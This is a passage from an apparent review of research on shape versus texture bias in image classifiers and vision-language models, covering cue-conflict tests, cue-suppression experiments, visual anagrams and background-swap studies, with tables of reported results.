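One of the paper's examples shows that texture can completely override shape. ResNet-50 labelled a cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. With elephant skin in place of the cat's fur, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also relied more on texture than on shape, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The averages don't show how widely results differed between categories. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found large differences between categories when it ran the test on newer models.

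People found it hard to ignore shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, they still showed a shape bias of about 70%. Telling people to ignore the texture made almost no difference, which suggests they were already going by shape.

These results showed that people and networks differ, but not that the networks relied on evidence people can't use. Elephant skin is a good sign of an elephant, and people recognised almost all the texture pictures when they saw them alone. A network that calls the altered cat an elephant is using evidence that people recognise but would overrule. The invisible non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found are a different kind of evidence. A shape-bias score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so it is only a partial measure of semantic alignment.

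### How much depends on training

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks use texture because it works well on ImageNet. To test this, they created Stylized-ImageNet by giving every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Objects kept their shapes, but their textures no longer helped to identify them. Small patches aren't enough to classify these images. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

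A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The researchers had made these images with a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, to avoid simply training for the test. Since the architecture was the same, the low original score must have come largely from the training images. The retrained network was also more robust to many kinds of image distortion, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both the repainted and ordinary images limited the drop to 74.6%.

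In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith asked in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* which parts of ordinary training cause texture bias. They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One of their tests used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form the outline of a different, larger letter. The large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

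Hermann and colleagues then looked at augmentation, the standard practice of randomly altering training images to add variety. This often involves cutting out a random part of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarging it. A small crop of a cow may show its coat but not its outline. When they always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in three other networks. Distorting the colours, blurring the image or adding noise also increased shape bias, probably because these changes make surface detail less reliable.

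The effects added up. In the table below, each row keeps all the changes from the rows above it.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
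| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network named the shape more than three times as often as the first, so its higher score didn't come only from giving fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, and the researchers generally saw this trade-off between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy.

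The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested several self-supervised methods, in which a network first learns from images without class labels. They then froze the network's convolutional layers and trained only the final layers to classify. In this setup, ResNet-50 scored 21.9% after ordinary supervised training, 32.3% after learning to tell how far an image had been rotated, and 14.4% after learning to match altered copies of the same image.

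SimCLR scored highest among the self-supervised ResNet-50s, at 37.0%. It also trains a network to match altered copies, but uses stronger alterations. Supervised training with the same alterations scored slightly higher, at 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage. The gain from rotation came mostly from the network becoming worse at naming the texture. Its texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8% of all images, while its shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

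Hermann and colleagues also extracted more information about shape from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected. A network that classifies an image by its texture may therefore have represented both cues but given more weight to texture.

### Transformers and training on captions

Vision transformers, which began to displace convolutional networks around 2021, divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them from the first layer. This might help them use the arrangement of a whole object. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of 45.4% for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, and 28.6% for ResNet-152, a large convolutional network. But ViT-B/16 was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

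Caption-trained CLIP scored about 60% when built on a large transformer. Training on captions doesn't explain this score by itself, because a CLIP built on ResNet-50 scored only 21%, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Further training on ImageNet labels reduced a transformer CLIP's score from about 60% to 32.1%. High scores therefore seem to have required both the transformer and the broader training on captions.

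Making these models bigger hasn't reliably increased their shape bias. Among the EVA-CLIP models, relatives of CLIP, one with about eight billion parameters scored 57.6%, while a smaller one scored 64.4%. Wolff and colleagues chose OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, another large relative, as their reference because it was the most human-like model they had access to, but its shape bias was only 60%. Google's image generator Imagen, used as a classifier, reached 99%, but Wolff and colleagues trace much of that to the low resolution at which it processes images.

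*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide an image encoder's training also moved its answers towards shape. The experiment used its own conflict images, based on a reduced version of ImageNet, so its results aren't directly comparable with the scores above.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP, to a large language model, which can then answer questions about the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the cue-conflict images with a lettered list of the 16 categories and asked which option best described the image, so no mapping from 1,000 classes was needed. The table gives results for some of these models and for the image classifiers above. The last column is the share of images on which the answer matched either cue. Only those answers counted towards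 shape bias.

| Model | Type | Shape bias | Answers matching a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classifier | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classifier | 45.4% | 63.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | trained on captions | 60.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4V | vision-language | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-VL Max | vision-language | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | vision-language | 64.1% | 82.3% |
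| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | vision-language | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | vision-language | 73.8% | 72.3% |

The 19 vision-language models that followed the instructions averaged 61.6%. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average was slightly higher, at 63.9%. GPT-4V's rate of matching answers was low partly because it refused to answer for about a tenth of the images.

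Most of these models scored well above ResNet-50, but much of the improvement was already present in their encoders. Eight of them used the same CLIP encoder, and all eight scored within about four points of that encoder alone. The language model did change individual answers, though. Gavrikov and colleagues think the encoder passes on information about both cues and the language model then selects one. In the three models they examined, the chosen answer had a probability close to 100%, and in LLaVA-NeXT 7B the second most likely answer usually didn't match the other cue.

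### Asking for shape

Because these models follow instructions, a user can ask them to focus on one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same request for texture. Asking for texture lowered shape bias noticeably, while asking for shape often had little effect. They then used another language model to write new prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts produced shape biases from 49% to 72%, without much change in the share of answers that matched either cue. The model scored 68.3% with the neutral question, so the prompts lowered its shape bias by up to about 19 points but raised it by at most about 4.

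The search used the same images as the final test, so these figures show that such prompts exist but not whether they would work as well on new images. People showed a similar asymmetry when told to ignore one cue, but they started from a shape bias of 96%. Changing the image had a far larger effect than changing the prompt. Cutting the images into small squares and shuffling the squares reduced InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 6.1%, and adding heavy noise raised it to 91.7%.

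These vision-language models all date from 2023 and early 2024, and there seem to be no comparable shape-bias scores for the multimodal models of 2026. The closest recent work is *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, among others. It used seven other conflicts, such as an object against a written word, the foreground against the background, and coarse structure against fine detail.

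When prompted to use the written word, all four models in the main comparison did so in more than 98% of their scored answers, but none followed the requested cue more than 68% of the time when it was coarse structure or fine detail. Larger models were easier to steer on average, whereas the 2024 study found no sign that a larger language model helped.

The 2026 study suggests that the failures occurred because a prompt can't easily select information that the language model has trouble reading. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to read each cue from the models' internal activations. These classifiers identified objects by their position in the image almost perfectly, but were at most 72% accurate for coarse structure and fine detail. When the researchers instead trained a few extra inputs for the image encoder and left the rest of the model unchanged, two models followed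 the requested level of detail 87% to 99% of the time.

The same explanation may not apply to shape. The 2024 study argued that encoders do pass on both shape and texture. If so, steering towards shape would be difficult because of how the language model chooses between them. Testing this would require using the same linear classifiers on the original cue-conflict images.

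## How preference for shape differs from reliance on it

A shape-bias score measures whether a network follows shape or texture when the two conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a cow they agree, and the score doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose on such photographs if one cue were removed. A network might follow texture in every conflict and still depend on shape to recognise cows in ordinary photographs.

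"Using shape" can mean at least four things. Preference is the choice a network makes when shape and texture conflict. Reliance is the accuracy it loses when researchers remove a cue from ordinary images. Sensitivity is how highly it ranks the correct class when given one cue alone, such as the contours of a cow without its coat. A network may also use the arrangement of the whole object, so that it responds to a head on a neck above four legs and not just to those parts somewhere in the picture. Much of the dispute over texture bias comes from researchers measuring different properties.

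### What a ratio hides

Kim and colleagues show the weakness of the shape-bias formula with two imaginary networks. One names the shape class on 8% of the images and the texture class on 2%. The other names the shape class on 80% and the texture class on 20%. Their scores are identical:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The second network recognises shapes ten times as often, but shape bias is a ratio, so this difference cancels out. For the same reason, a network's shape bias can rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

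Something like this happens when engineers quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. At lower precision, the networks showed more shape bias on the cue-conflict images but were less accurate on ordinary photographs. When tested on each cue separately, they were worse at recognising both shape and texture.

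A network with a low score may still represent shape internally. Hermann and colleagues could use the activations in AlexNet's convolutional layers to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, even though AlexNet's own answers favour texture. Using a late layer of ResNet-50, they could identify shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Shape became harder to identify closer to the output in both networks, so the last steps seem to discard some of it.

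### How the test images favour texture

Style transfer also covers the background, so the cat with elephant skin has elephant skin all around it, and the texture fills much more of the image than the cat does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) measured the effect by editing the original cue-conflict images and testing the same ResNet-50 on each version.

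| Cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Answers matching a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| No texture behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| No texture behind the object, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |

Removing the background texture tripled the network's shape bias without any retraining. The share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture hardly changed, so the bias rose because the network named the shape more often, on about 44% of the images instead of 14%.

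*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, and shape bias rose in every model tested. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Fenil Doshi and colleagues later tested 86 networks on original images and on the same images with the background masked. Masking the background raised shape bias in ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images would have.

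The background probably doesn't explain the whole gap between networks and people, since 66.3% is still far below the 95.9% that people scored on the original images. Geirhos and colleagues had also run a control experiment in which they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background empty. People still went by shape, and the results largely matched those of the main experiment, though the researchers found them much harder to interpret.

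The images can also make either cue hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures when Geirhos and colleagues showed them alone, so combining the cues probably made the textures harder to identify. Combining them can also obscure the shape, as in a picture of a keyboard with the texture of elephant skin, where the keyboard is hardly visible.

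The "texture" may itself contain shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point to an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs. Contours and parts of objects can remain after the texture is transferred, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to pieces of chairs. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the original experiment made people more likely to choose shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

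### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts altogether. They start with an ordinary photograph, suppress one cue and measure how much accuracy remains.

To suppress global shape, the outline and arrangement of the whole object, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid of squares and shuffle them. This breaks up the object's outline but leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, big enough to hold a dog's face. To disrupt local shape, the contours of parts, they use a 6 × 6 grid, which produces pieces about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the face as well. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours of a similar colour. The filter smooths the fur but mostly preserves the edge between the dog and the grass. To remove colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

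To compare the networks with people, the researchers chose 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw a given photograph in only one version, either the original or one with a single cue suppressed. The pictures appeared as briefly as in the cue-conflict test, but participants chose from an alphabetical grid of class names instead of icons and could also click "not clear". The researchers then tested the networks on the same images.

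The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
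| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most, both for people and for every network. The basic ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and 80% when texture was smoothed, while people kept 76% and 98%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. Better training can reduce the reliance on local shape, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

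The comparison between 28% and 80% is less reliable than it looks, because the two changes are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 ImageNet photographs, using standard measures of texture (fine detail) and shape (edge structure). The bilateral filter left the texture measures at 52% of their original value, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left the shape measures at 18%. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape would presumably have reduced the network's performance more.

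Comparing people with networks on the same altered images avoids this problem. The basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy to the smoothing, while people lost 2%. So the network relied on texture considerably more than people did, even if it relied still more on local shape.

Shuffling also adds straight seams, so the researchers measured their effect by copying them onto unshuffled images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The seams caused much of its drop in score, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91% with the seams and 35% with the shuffle.

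The scoring rule also made the networks look worse, because a network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people only had to pick the right category. When the researchers accepted the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. Part of the newer networks' advantage may come from familiarity, because their training included images with pieces cut out or replaced.

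A similar experiment gave the opposite result for an ordinary convolutional network. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed texture with a process that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a random piece of the same photograph. ResNet-101 classified 32.6% of the texture-free images correctly and 84.8% of the shape-free ones.

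The disagreement might come from the heavier smoothing, the irregular seams or the scoring, but not from the number of pieces, since 32 cells is close to the 36 squares of Burgert and colleagues. A network's apparent reliance on shape or texture depends heavily on how researchers remove the cue. Rankings of networks seem more stable, since the measure that Heinert and colleagues derived from these accuracies correlated strongly with shape bias on cue-conflict images across 43 classifiers. The cue-conflict test may therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two networks leans more towards shape, though not to how much either relies on it.

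### Photographs, scans and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

On everyday photographs, disrupting local shape again reduced accuracy the most. The average ImageNet class kept 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and 62% when texture was smoothed, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Local shape mattered unusually little for classes such as corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras, which people might well recognise by their surface too.

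Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets. Colour carries diagnostic information in photographs of skin lesions and in stained tissue. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour to remove. Smoothing the texture moderately hurt the networks for tissue and blood cells, and hurt those for skin and retinal images much less.

On satellite and aerial images, by contrast, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on all five datasets, and disrupting shape reduced it less than it did on photographs. Many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are surface patterns with no characteristic outline. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance than networks trained from scratch when texture or colour was suppressed in these images.

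Shape is a reasonable stand-in for human-meaningful evidence only when the classes are objects that people name by shape. Someone who identifies farmland from the air probably goes by its texture, so a network that relies more on shape would not obviously be better aligned with people. Burgert and colleagues tested people only on everyday photographs, so the comparison still lacks human results for scans and satellite images.

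### Showing one cue alone

Kim and colleagues measure sensitivity by giving a network an image that contains only one cue. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 images.

To make a shape image, the researchers cut the object out of its background, blur its interior to suppress the texture, and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they take patches from inside the object, excluding its outline, and rearrange them to fill the picture. People named 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images correctly. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% on the shape images and 63% on the texture images when choosing among all 1,000 classes.

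The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking. For N shape images,

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ_i 1/r_i

where r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 1/2, and a hundredth place as 1/100. If a network ranks "clock" first, second and fourth for three drawings of clocks, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Texture sensitivity works the same way, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

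BagNets are a useful check because they can't respond to contours larger than a patch. The version with 9-pixel patches had a shape sensitivity of only 0.05 but a texture sensitivity of 0.72, which is higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's.

The new scores and the old shape bias often disagree about the effects of training. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
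|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 36.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 64.3% | 0.496 | 0.514 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly worse at recognising shapes. On the new images, its shape preference was 49%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 50%. Across 12 adversarially trained networks, the increase in shape preference was highly significant on cue-conflict images, but there was no significant change on the new images (p = 0.489). By contrast, the modern recipe greatly improved recognition of shapes and also helped with textures, but slightly reduced shape bias.

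The high shape bias of adversarially trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to recognise shapes better. But adversarial training may still affect how networks use shape. Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that it matched their expectations, and they expected adversarial training not to change shape preference.

The result also depends on the choice of categories. When the researchers repeated the analysis with less distinctive ones, adversarial training did have a significant effect on preference (p = 0.006), and none of the methods meant to promote shape did. They see this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but the dissociation may not hold for the many classes that people recognise by a mixture of cues. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a network's "preference" compares how well it recognises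 shape categories such as clocks with how well it recognises texture categories such as coral.

White contours leave out some of what people mean by shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues note that many tests focus on an object's outer contour, although internal contours, shading and shadows on the object also convey its shape. The drawings in REFINED-BIAS keep internal contours but lose the shading, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings may not fully capture three-dimensional form.

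They also tested Burgert and colleagues' shuffling and smoothing method in the same way, but it did not show the expected increase in shape preference after training designed to promote shape. However, they had to convert the results into a single preference score for this comparison. Burgert and colleagues report the loss from each cue separately, which avoids the problem with ratios.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

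Neither the contour drawings nor the shuffling experiment settles whether networks use the arrangement of the whole object. A network could recognise the contour drawing of a clock from its hands and numerals without using their positions. With the 3 × 3 grid, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83%, so the parts of most everyday photographs contain enough evidence to identify the object.

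Doshi and colleagues therefore built images that can't be identified from their separate parts. Each of their visual anagrams consists of 16 square pieces. One set of pieces forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two images contain identical patches of colour and texture, so a network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces would have to classify them the same way.

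To make the anagrams, the researchers used a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise from a random image in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for the image as it is, using the prompt for a wolf, and once for the image with its pieces rearranged, using the prompt for an elephant. The method then moves the second estimate's pieces back to their original positions, adds the two estimates and removes the combined noise. The image gradually comes to show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

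The test has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[both images in pair i are correct]

Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network can't raise its score just by ignoring texture, because it still has to tell the two arrangements apart.

The best networks, all vision transformers trained on captions or unlabelled images, came close to human performance. SigLIP ViT-B/16, a relative of CLIP, scored 77.8%, as did the much larger EVA-CLIP G/14. DINOv2-B/14, trained on unlabelled images, scored 61.1%, compared with 16.7% for ResNet-50. The transformer architecture alone wasn't enough, since a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels scored only 23.6%, despite slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than SigLIP (76.4% against 75.0%). The networks were also trained on different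 amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether captions, self-supervision or the variety of the data explains the higher scores.

Training on stylised images, adversarial training and Top-K sparsity all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Top-K sparsity keeps only the strongest responses in a layer and sets the others to zero. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) had found that this increases shape bias even in a network that has already been trained. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the score. Robustness to noise also correlated more strongly with the score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62).

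A classifier could take a shortcut by using the small local patterns that form at the seams between neighbouring pieces. BagNets can detect such patterns but can't combine distant parts, and they scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the patterns are evidently not enough on their own.

The researchers then looked for the mechanism in DINOv2-B/14. A transformer's patches exchange information through attention. The score dropped sharply when the researchers restricted each patch in a middle layer to neighbours one or two patches away, but it changed little when they blocked those neighbours and left only the more distant patches. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range exchange. EVA-CLIP's later layers represented two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces as more alike than pictures of two different animals made from the same pieces. No layer of ResNet-50 did this.

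The anagrams are generated paintings of animals on a grey background, not photographs, so some networks may do badly partly because the style is unfamiliar. The same problem led Geirhos and colleagues to give up silhouettes and line drawings as their main test. A high score is therefore good evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts, but a low score is more ambiguous. ResNet-50's internal responses do suggest that it relies mainly on the pieces rather than their arrangement.

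### Whether texture bias is built into convolution

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) rejects the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. Kayyam argues that ordinary convolutional networks are biased towards texture because of their architecture, and that more data or augmentation won't fix this. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small neighbourhood, which favours local patterns. Pooling then merges neighbouring responses so that small shifts don't matter, which discards the exact positions that define a global shape.

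Kayyam objects that the suppression experiments never fully remove either cue, since a smoothed photograph keeps some texture and a shuffled one keeps some shape. The published abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that evidence for shape bias typically reflects local fragments rather than the whole object's structure.

To separate shape from texture, Kayyam built an artificial task with two classes, striped squares and dotted circles, so a network could learn the task from either cue. The objects varied in size and position on a neutral background. After training, Kayyam swapped the textures (the conflict test) and also tested each cue without the other (the suppression test). Networks that had been almost perfect on the original pairing followed the texture and got the swapped images wrong. They were also more accurate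 with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two tests agreed.

Burgert and colleagues concede the point about residual cues, and in their own measurements, about half of the texture remained after smoothing. Their result concerns local shape, so it is compatible with Kayyam's claim that convolutional networks neglect global shape. The disagreement is mainly about whether contours of parts count as shape and whether training can change what a network uses.

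Kayyam's experiment is too small to support the argument on the second question. Its images had 784 pixels (28 by 28), compared with 50,176 in a standard ImageNet input. The networks were also small, and Kayyam trained them from scratch on 5,000 images for ten passes in batches of 256, or about 200 updates. The experiment shows which of two equally reliable cues a small network picks up first, but it is weak evidence about a large network trained on a million photographs in which neither cue is perfectly reliable.

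Kayyam reports that texture alone consistently beat shape alone across the networks tested, including a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, so the result isn't specific to convolutional networks. A multilayer perceptron has no local neighbourhoods or pooling, so these can't explain why it favoured texture. The stripes and dots in this task may have been easier to learn than the difference between a small square and a small circle.

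Kayyam found that changing a convolutional network's architecture to make its activations sparse led it to follow shape more often, without any change to the data or the loss. But the improvement disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and Kayyam presents the method as a proof of principle, not a solution.

Larger networks provide better evidence on both sides. Burgert and colleagues found that modern training raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, and Kim and colleagues found that similar training raised the same architecture's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that better training leaves convolutional networks as dependent on texture as before. Kayyam's narrower claim about global shape has more support. Neither stylised images nor adversarial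 training taught convolutional networks to solve the anagrams, and the networks that did solve them were all transformers. But the transformer trained on class labels mostly failed too, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would be to train a large convolutional network on SigLIP's captions or DINOv2's images and then give it the anagrams.

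## Testing whether the evidence lies in the object itself

A network that relies more on shape than texture could still be responding to the shape of a fence behind a cow. Tests that separate shape from texture don't show which part of the image the network is using or what that part depicts. Researchers can test in several ways whether a prediction depends on the object or on something that often appears with it.

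### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and built two main test sets. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a bird ends up in another bird's surroundings. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. The score is the difference between the two:

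background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would overstate the effect of changing the background, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Same both have these flaws, so the flaws should mostly cancel out when the two sets are compared.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 points. The same architecture trained only on the nine broad classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Finer classes and more training images each explained little of the difference. More accurate networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

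The worst case is much worse than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead. The researchers also estimate that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly, because it classified the original photographs correctly but failed when the objects had random backgrounds. That estimate has no Mixed-Same control, so some of those failures may come from the pasting.

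Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the two conditions with a scale. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights u for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between classes i and j is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

which they averaged over ten networks after putting the values on a common scale. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. In all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell as the object became less related to the background's original class. The drop from the closest pairs to the most distant was between 9 and 19 points, and the trend survived controls for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

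The result depends on how distance is measured. Distances from WordNet and from CLIP's text encoder gave differently shaped curves, and nobody has checked the scale against human judgements of similarity. Some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, even helped more when they were less related to the object.

The network made some errors even though it had detected the object. Bersch and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 sometimes gave the wrong answer when its internal responses to many image patches matched the correct class. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers, based partly on how compactly their supporting patches were grouped, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. The researchers chose the rule using the same images, so it may do less well on new ones.

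### Robust networks can depend more on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often widens the background gap, which should shrink if the training taught networks to use the object. Nine of ten ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than ordinary ResNets, as did five of ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

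Their explanation, worked out for a linear model, is that an ℓ2 attacker has a fixed total amount of change to divide among the features. If a network uses only the cow, the attacker can apply all of that change to the cow, but if the network also uses the grass, the attacker has to split it between the two. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full limit without having to change others less, so using the grass helps only when its signal is large compared with the cow's.

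Moayeri and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, provided that the test images had the tint too. They call the example contrived, but it is a clear case in which evidence that people would dismiss made a classifier harder to fool.

### Core and spurious features

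A background swap treats everything outside the object alike, and it requires a clean cut-out of the object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, instead asked people to judge individual features. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it. Whether a feature is core or spurious can depend on the class. In a follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) give the example of a mountain, which is core for "volcano" but spurious for "Alpine ibex".

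The method starts with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because its features are easier for people to interpret. For each class, the researchers pick the five features in the last internal layer that contribute most to the prediction. For each feature, five workers see five images that activate it strongly, heat maps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it. They then vote on whether the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background.

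Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, workers judged 4,370 features to be core and 630 to be spurious. In 357 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and in 15 of those classes all five were.

The heat maps then serve as masks for testing any other network. If m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and z is random noise, the test image is

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

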